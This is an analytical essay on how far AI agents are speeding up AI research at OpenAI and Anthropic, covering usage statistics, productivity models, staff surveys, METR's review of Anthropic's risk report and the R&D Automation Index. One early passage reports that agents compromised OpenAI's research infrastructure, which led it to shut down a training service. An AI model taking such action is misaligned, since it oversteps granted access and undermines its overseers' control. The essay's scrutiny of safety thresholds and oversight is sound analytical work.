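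The timing of the increase is a reason not to use spending as a measure of progress. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use levelled off at about $150 to $165 in early summer, then rose steeply from late July, reaching roughly $600. On 20 July, OpenAI had temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Spending on agents therefore rose sharply just as OpenAI placed new restrictions on work on its most important models. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

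When OpenAI restricted Astra further in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week. Research as a whole continued as researchers shifted to other models, making up for about 85% of the fall.

Some of the largest growth figures are for the tokens that agents produce. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that the median employee in its research department produced 56 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with a 13-fold increase in the legal department. OpenAI's lawyers probably did not do 13 times as much legal work, so the growth in research tokens may also overstate the growth in research done.

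OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens into the six categories of Epoch AI's task list. Token use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Token counts may understate the agents' part in planning, because a recommendation to drop a project can take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too, so agents may not be the main reason.

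### The "automated research intern"

In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. By this it means a system that completes clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for "a few days".

This is a modest claim in some ways. Somebody has to define the task and direct the work, so an intern could operate at level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale without ever reaching level 5. The definition also sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need. An agent that completed one such task in five, with regular guidance, could arguably qualify.

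OpenAI reported how often its agents needed human help. It used an AI classifier to judge which of its researchers' tasks had succeeded and to estimate how long each would have taken a person. Over the six months before the post, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, since the definition allows for human direction. But the finding doesn't support the more ambitious part of the definition, because eight hours is well short of "a few days".

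According to the November update, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update.

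| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Because success rates differ so much between task types, this could greatly change the overall rate. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and agents always complete 79% of the former and 25% of the latter. If monitoring grows from a tenth to half of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 52%, though the agents have not improved. Changes in delegation can also lower the rate, because people tend to give harder tasks to an agent they have learned to trust. OpenAI groups tasks by length,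 which removes only part of this bias.

Anthropic reports a much higher number, a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The two companies use different tasks, difficulty categories and judges, so the figures can't show whose agents are better. Both also use AI judges, which may overlook the same mistakes as the agents.

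### Speeding up a fixed piece of training code

Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

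Since the task stays the same, the results are good evidence that the models have improved at it. The size of the speed-up is harder to interpret. If the original program takes 520 seconds, the person's fourfold speed-up cuts that to 130 seconds and the model's 52-fold speed-up cuts it to 10. The model's version is 13 times as fast as the person's, but the gap sounds much smaller when described as the share of running time removed, which is 98% for the model and 75% for the person. The person also worked under a time limit, so the human figure doesn't show what an expert would achieve in a week.

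Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training. How much a model can speed up the code depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and a company has usually spent years removing waste from the code for its largest training runs.

A second Anthropic experiment gave the agents more freedom, letting them come up with their own hypotheses and design every experiment. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power.

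As in the benchmarks, the agents did very well once they had a numerical score to improve, and their work went well beyond tuning code. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in an ordinary week.

### Choosing the next step

A developer without such a number has to judge what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models do this, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models only the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned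 out, then decided whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test uses only moments when Anthropic's staff had chosen badly, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better research judgement than they do. Anthropic acknowledges this, and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. As an illustration, if one research decision in ten were an unhelpful detour and the rest were strong, a model with those success rates would do better than the researcher in about 24% of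 cases (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%).

The 20% result also indicates that the judge doesn't favour every suggestion from another Claude. However, the judge had information that the researcher's choice had led nowhere, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might also have failed. To find out, Anthropic would have to go back to the same point and run both.

Even so, the test suggests that a researcher who is stuck could ask Claude for a second opinion and often get a better idea than her own. The difficulty is knowing when she is stuck, because if she always followed Claude's advice, she would give up many of her own good decisions.

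Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a smaller decision than choosing what goes into a new model. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers said in November that people had come up with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. Those working on post-training and safety monitoring said the same of GPT-6.2 Astra, but some in pre-training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

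### From faster coding to faster research

By Amdahl's law, a company can write far more code, run far more agents and launch far more experiments, yet make only modestly faster progress. Progress here means better models, or equally good ones that need less computing power.

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a project and becomes ten times faster. The whole project is then 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1 / 0.64, or 1.56 times faster. Coding now takes only about 6% of the remaining time, so doubling its speed again would raise the total speed-up only to 1.61. If coding is ten times faster but people have to spend a tenth of the original project time checking the extra code, the total speed-up falls to 1 / 0.74, or 1.35.

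This calculation assumes that each project still needs the same amount of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that if this were true, Anthropic's code output could not have risen eightfold. Total code could grow only as fast as the research itself, and if coding had been half the work, even instant coding could at most double both. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be using code differently, either in place of other work or for jobs that were once not worth the effort.

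Kwa's model allows for some of this. He assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If coding took half their time before AI, and *M* is the growth in code output, their own research output grows by

*M*^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.8.

The result hardly changes if code substitutes for other work somewhat better or worse than this formula implies, but it depends on how valuable the new lines are. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The table shows how the result changes if AI helps less with the most important code, and if its code is also about 1.8 times as wordy as human code, Kwa's rough central estimate from that trial.

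| Assumption about the new code | Growth in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up the most important code less | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same, and AI's code is 1.8 times as wordy | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

Research speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If each researcher produces 2.8 times as much and computing power stays constant, research becomes 1.8 times as fast. With the lowest value in the table, it becomes 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code would therefore speed up research by perhaps 40% to 80%.

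Kwa's own central estimate is that AI multiplies researchers' output by about 2.5, and he thinks a value below 2 is unlikely. His model leaves out AI's help with tasks other than coding, so the true effect could be larger. It could also be smaller if people write code because it has become fun or convenient. Kwa says some METR colleagues generate elaborate tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies in a project. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

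### Where the extra code goes

Studies of ordinary software work show that when AI speeds up writing code, the work of reviewing it before use can grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company with what the paper calls a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

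The company coped mainly by merging more changes without human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If both comparisons start from the same period, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

In the study, requests to undo an earlier change rose 1.4-fold per developer while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, which is encouraging for the company because developers were undoing a smaller share of changes. But people undo only the mistakes they notice, and with less human review they may notice fewer. After the mandate, AI-written changes took 22% longer from start to finish than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. He and colleagues caution that developers may have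 been giving AI the more complicated jobs.

*Comprehension Audits* found a similar trend in AI developers' public code, where people reviewed a smaller share of changes as signs of automation increased. In most periods, people were also less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active developers more than AI-written code in general.

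Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has Claude check every proposed change as well. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that this automated review would have caught about a third of them, which is useful but not enough to rely on alone.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared developers' coding activity with what they released. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

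AI research differs somewhat from this, because a failed experiment can be worth running even if it produces nothing anyone will download, and much of a research team's code is meant to be used once. The studies are still the closest outside check on the companies' figures, and they suggest that coding activity can rise several times as much as finished work.

Randomised trials would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers were 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may be the ones that benefit most from AI. Self-reports also have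 problems. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median participant claimed to work three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

### What the companies and Naam conclude

OpenAI expects research to speed up less than its figures for code and experiments would imply. It says that the tasks AI is worst at will become the bottleneck and that computing power may run short. It still considers the data consistent with the view of many of its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

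Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion and expects the gains from AI to compound. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. In its view, Claude already does this well, so each researcher could steer far more work than before, even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well.

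In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps researchers but doubts that a runaway loop is near. He focuses on how long OpenAI's agents can work without help. In the September data, they succeeded unaided on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on three-hour tasks.

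This is a strong argument against the idea that OpenAI's training pipeline could soon run by itself. If a project consisted of ten consecutive steps, each with an 86% chance of success and no way to recover from a failure, it would succeed only 22% of the time. Real agents can often detect failures and retry, so the true odds are better. But a full research project has far more than ten steps, and agents don't always notice when a result is wrong.

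Naam's argument is much weaker on speed, because it counts a task as a failure if a person had to step in at all. An agent that needs some help can still save a researcher most of the work. The comparison with METR's benchmark is also loose, as Naam acknowledges, because the tasks are different.

OpenAI's newer data somewhat narrow the gap between benchmark results and real research. By October, its agents were completing almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves, twice the share in March. But on METR's benchmark, the task length at which Mythos Preview succeeds half the time was at least 16 hours, so real research still looks considerably harder than the benchmark.

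Naam also calculates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also found that it falls short, but they estimated it at a little over half the required strength, so it would have to increase by less than a factor of two.

All of this activity should eventually produce better models. The Russian report notes that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own measurements. That is about 17% faster, a small difference compared with an elevenfold rise in agent labour, and the two versions of the index may not be exactly comparable. Naam sees no sign so far that AI progress is accelerating. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a later article on the same blog,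 contrasts this with METR's guess, based partly on private data, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

The index may respond too slowly to show yet whether the agents are as useful as OpenAI's researchers believe. OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its staff only in June 2026, and a model released that autumn depended partly on research done before then. If the agents are that useful, the index should climb noticeably faster in 2027, although a large increase in computing power could have the same effect.

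## Staff surveys, company risk reports and outside reviews

AI companies' safety policies call for stronger safeguards before AI speeds up their research to a dangerous degree, so the companies can't wait until they can settle the question with a capability index. The large developers have therefore set thresholds for automated AI research, and they publish their own judgements of whether they have crossed them, often when they release a model. They base these judgements on benchmarks, activity statistics and surveys in which staff estimate how useful the models are. Anthropic's judgement in early 2026 rested mainly on a survey of sixteen people.

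### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, has two tests for automated AI research. One is whether a model could substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. The other is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this doubling as two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

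A company can apply the substitution test as soon as it has a trained model. The acceleration test takes longer, because a few fast months might be luck. The company also has to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff, chips and data.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds differently in their 2025 frameworks, which either company may since have revised. OpenAI's "High" level was a model that helped as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Its "Critical" level was fully automated AI research, shown either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, OpenAI's threshold would be 4 weeks and Anthropic's about 10.

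Google DeepMind had one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The first level does not have a set threshold for "substantially". Google DeepMind tested models in 2025 with RE-Bench, while OpenAI used both public benchmarks such as MLE-bench and problems from its own work.

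In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research staff and had not crossed its threshold for acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reaches the same two conclusions. The model "remains far from substituting" for the company's scientists and engineers, and internal measures show some acceleration but no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models estimated about 1.7 times.

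*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents in which Anthropic gave different answers for its newest model and for the company. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, dated 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

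Zinner points out that both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But if a company can meet a threshold before any of its models does, tests of the current model alone can't show whether the company has met it. Outsiders would also need the company's forecasts and the reasons for them.

Anthropic postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to January so that it could first improve its protection of model weights and its alignment standards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

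### The case Anthropic made in February

The best public record of how such a judgement can go wrong concerns an earlier, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" because, it argued, the model was far from able to automate all the work in AI research. Anthropic treated AI research, the field it knows best, as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, such as cyberwarfare, and reasoned that if the model couldn't automate AI research, the risk was low in every field.

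Anthropic could no longer establish the first step with its own benchmarks. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research suite. It scored 0.613 on another, which included scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic had decided in advance that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The model also solved an average of about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software.

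Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving by asking how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. Its best estimate, made with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. The survey was therefore the main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job.

### Sixteen people and one question

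Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4" in its job grades) within three months, given some improvements to its harness and tools. It reported that none of them thought it could. Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

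METR reviewed this part of the report and published its findings in May as *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review has two versions. METR recommends the original, which covers the report as METR received it. The updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

Anthropic's count of the survey answers was inaccurate. Five of the sixteen respondents had at first chosen something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Four of them then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. The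 accurate result was fifteen answers below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one non-answer.

One of the sixteen answers was missing, which mattered more because the other fifteen were weak evidence. They were weak mainly because the lowest option covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If all sixteen people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been unanimous in Anthropic's favour, even though 40% is nowhere near "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

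The follow-ups may also have introduced a bias, because Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied higher risk. If, for example, three of those five people and three of the other eleven had misread the question, the follow-ups would correct three of the mistakes and leave the other three. The total would then shift towards low risk even if everyone answered honestly and without pressure. METR had a different worry, that staff might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation. It had no particular reason to think this had happened, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

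The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", referred to a stricter level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether that level applied. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue, along with the small sample. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, fifteen identical answers would be statistically compatible with up to about 18% of all staff disagreeing.

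METR's more fundamental objection, discussed in the first section, was that AI research can accelerate dangerously before it is fully automated. METR said it was "uncertain" whether Anthropic's claim about full automation was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though it thought this was probably true.

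### Why METR agreed anyway

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but still insufficient. METR agreed because of its own testing of the model and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a risky field of research.

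This is a reasonable way to judge a model that has been on the market for months. It would not have worked in February, when Anthropic had to make its judgement, and it doesn't work for a model that only the company's own researchers use. The period of internal use matters most for automated AI research, because that is when the model could be helping to build its successor.

Anthropic responded to the review, and METR expected it to make clear that one person had never answered and to add that the question had specified "modest" improvements to the harness, a word the report had left out. METR therefore dropped both complaints from the updated version of its review, which describes the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. It kept its objections to the reasoning, because correcting the count does not address the answer options or the gap between full automation and fast progress.

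By August, Anthropic had changed the test itself as well as its wording. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes to its policy. Testing for acceleration partly meets METR's main objection, whether or not METR's review prompted the change. It also makes it more important to know how much AI speeds up research, which a survey about replacing entry-level staff was not designed to measure.

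### How productive staff say they are

The February survey did include one question about speed. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The lowest estimate therefore equals 1.3 times their productivity without AI, the median twice, and the highest about eight times.

In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about its next major model, Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much as they would without any AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR collected later estimates through interviews and informal polls on Slack.

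| When | Who answered | Model | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2026 | 16 technical staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Mythos Preview | About 4 times (median) |
| A few months before METR's report | Staff using the model | Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| Autumn 2026 | Staff using the model | Anthropic's best internal model | About 12 times (average) |

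The samples and questions differ, so the table can't give a reliable growth rate. But people at Anthropic feel that each new model helps them more than the last.

The March poll was better designed than the February one in some respects. It had eight times as many respondents, and it asked only about projects they would have worked on anyway. Without that restriction, the poll could have overstated the time saved. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the job. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so counting it as four years saved would exaggerate the gain.

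Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below fourfold. It noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and that METR had found developers overestimating how much AI helps them.

That finding comes from METR's randomised trial of early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

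The measured slowdown is out of date. The tools have improved enormously since, and METR's 2026 follow-up pointed towards a speed-up, though with wide margins of error. The gap between belief and measurement remains more relevant, because experts who had just finished the tasks were wrong even about whether AI had helped. METR cites its experience with such trials as a reason to doubt the Anthropic survey, particularly when staff have to guess what a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

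No comparable trial exists for the staff of a leading AI company, so nobody knows how far to discount the fourfold or twelvefold estimates. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated their gains by the same factor as the developers in 2025 (119/80, or about 1.5), a fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. But there is no reason to expect the same error, since the tools and the work have both changed so much.

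### More output is not the same as faster progress

Even a perfectly accurate survey of productivity would not answer the question in Anthropic's acceleration test, which is how quickly the company's models improve.

If a researcher who used to prepare one experiment a week can now prepare twelve, but her team has enough computing power for only four, the other eight have to wait. If she used to run her most promising idea first, the three extra experiments will on average be less valuable than the one she would have run anyway. Measured by experiments prepared, her output has risen twelvefold, but she certainly isn't making discoveries twelve times as fast. Anthropic describes a similar problem across the company, where staff working with Claude have come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

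In its November assessment, METR measured progress directly, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

The gap between 1.9 and 12 partly reflects different baselines. Staff compared their work with having no AI, whereas METR compared progress with an earlier period when AI was already of some help. The twelvefold figure also comes only from people using the best internal model. But if the whole research staff had become twelve times as productive, progress should have been nearly four times as fast even without more computing power, according to the rule of thumb Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt. That is about twice the speed-up METR measured. Staff are probably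 overestimating their gains, or much of the extra output contributes little to better models.

The choice of baseline also affects whether Anthropic had crossed its own twofold threshold by October. If the pace doubled and AI caused about 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as in the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. That is just below the threshold. But if AI had already made research 15% faster during the baseline period, its total effect would be 1.8 × 1.15, or about 2.1 times, which is above the threshold.

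This difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. METR estimates the overall acceleration at about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic, which had the same data and more, announced five days after the assessment that it had met the threshold because of where it expected to be. Both readings are defensible given the uncertainty, and when a threshold depends on such fine distinctions, people will rarely be able to tell on the day that a company has crossed it.

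### What private access adds

Anthropic's public documents revealed some of the problems with the February survey. The system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that five people had at first given other answers and that Anthropic had followed up with them. The public documents did not disclose that one of the five never answered, that the lowest option went up to 50%, or how the survey described its purpose. METR learned these details because Anthropic gave it the survey questions and answered its queries. Without this information, the survey would have appeared small but unanimous.

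The November assessment, based on eleven weeks of access, shows a larger benefit. Anthropic gave METR the benchmark scores of models it had not released, including three better than anything the public had seen. These scores rule out the explanation that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. As thezvi points out, one could argue for that explanation using only the public models. An outsider who carefully analysed every published benchmark result could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion, because the most informative models were missing.

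METR could also look for other causes of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, it considered a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. It thought these might have started the acceleration but that they could not explain why it had lasted. Ruling out other causes is the hardest part of Anthropic's acceleration test to check from outside, because different causes can produce the same steeper line on a chart.

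Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if acceleration is itself the danger, but it applies most strongly to the evidence outsiders most need.

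McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and said it was hard to tell exactly how much. A company's agreement with its reviewer is less reassuring when the company chose the reviewer and supplied the data, but METR's finding here was not flattering to Anthropic.

The terms of access have also improved. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, though it did not and removed nothing. In the autumn, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

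Reviews are still slow compared with the pace of development. The spring review took from early March to late April to write and did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using. METR published its review of the August risk report on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the 15 July cut-off for the models it covered. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI now advances about as much in sixteen weeks as it used to in thirty-two.

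## Scoring how automated one organisation is

An outside review takes months, but a company can rate its own work as often as it likes and publish the result as a single number. Anthropic published such a number, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. Its main result was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In the same post, Anthropic gave figures on how it oversees its AI agents and divides its computing power.

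The index is a serious attempt to measure something outsiders otherwise have to guess at. But a percentage of "work" depends on what the company counts as a task, who rates it and how tasks are weighted, and reasonable choices can lead to very different scores.

### How Anthropic built its index

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks using internal work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an Italian report, adds that Anthropic sampled 20% of activity each week and that an agent based on Claude did the cataloguing.

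The next step was to sort the tasks into 542 types at several levels of detail. The 378 most specific types each cover about 40 of the sampled tasks on average, and the other 164 are presumably broader headings. The list is about six times as fine as Epoch AI's, which its creators call a first version.

The two lists also have different origins. Outsiders wrote Epoch AI's list and could easily have missed tasks that only insiders know about. Anthropic's list comes from what people and agents at the company did, but it can include only work that leaves a record. The records may contain nothing about two researchers' decision over lunch to abandon a project, but plenty about a minor repair if an agent logged every step.

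Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model used those findings to assign an automation level on Epoch AI's scale.

Anthropic also compared the July tasks with a set from January, which guards against a common problem with fixed lists, that they miss new work. Suppose people spent 100 hours a week on the tasks in a January list, and AI has since taken over 60 of those hours. If people now spend those 60 hours on tasks that weren't on the list, such as untangling the work of several agents, a score based on the old list would rise sharply even though people work as much as before. TecnoAndroid reports that the comparison found no increase in entirely new human tasks.

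That result is reassuring, but human work can also grow within an old category, as code review has at Anthropic.

### What "leads 26%" means

We can roughly estimate how the work divides between the levels from the published shares. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

| Automation level | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
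|---|---|
| 5 (autonomous) | None |
| 4 (leads) | 26% |
| 3 (collaborates) | Between 64% and 74% |
| 0 to 2 | Less than 10% |

Claude could be doing more than half of the work, although the headline figure is 26% and Claude is not in sole charge of any of it. The 26% covers only work at level 4, which people still supervise, but AI also does large chunks of level-3 tasks. As an illustration, assume that AI contributes 90% of the effort at level 4, half at level 3 and nothing below that. If 65% of the work is at level 3, AI contributes about 56% of the total effort (0.26 × 90% + 0.65 × 50%).

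The absence of level 5 may reflect Anthropic's rules on human approval as well as the limits of what Claude can do.

The rise from below 1% to 26% may look steeper than the underlying change, because the figure counts only tasks that have reached level 4. If a quarter of the work was just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have brought all of it to that level by August. Large improvements within level 3 would not have changed the figure.

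### Claude as the rater

People would take a long time to read the records of 15,000 tasks, so using Claude makes it practical to repeat the exercise often. The drawback is that Anthropic is using its own model to rate how much work that model does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and that no standard method exists for such measurements. IT之家 and TecnoAndroid describe the rating procedure in some detail but don't mention people checking the ratings.

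Claude might be biased in its own favour, but even mistakes that favour neither side can inflate the score. Suppose 20% of tasks are really at level 4 and the other 80% at level 3, and the rater confuses the two in one case out of ten, in both directions. The measured share at level 4 would be

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

The rater is equally likely to misjudge either kind of task, but four times as many tasks are at level 3, so more level 3 tasks end up in the wrong group.

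The February figure suggests that the real problem is smaller than this. If the rater had wrongly promoted one task in ten in February, it would have reported about 10% at level 4, not less than 1%. This holds only if Anthropic used the same rater and rules for both months. Mistakes may also have become more common since February, because August probably had more borderline cases, which are the hardest to judge.

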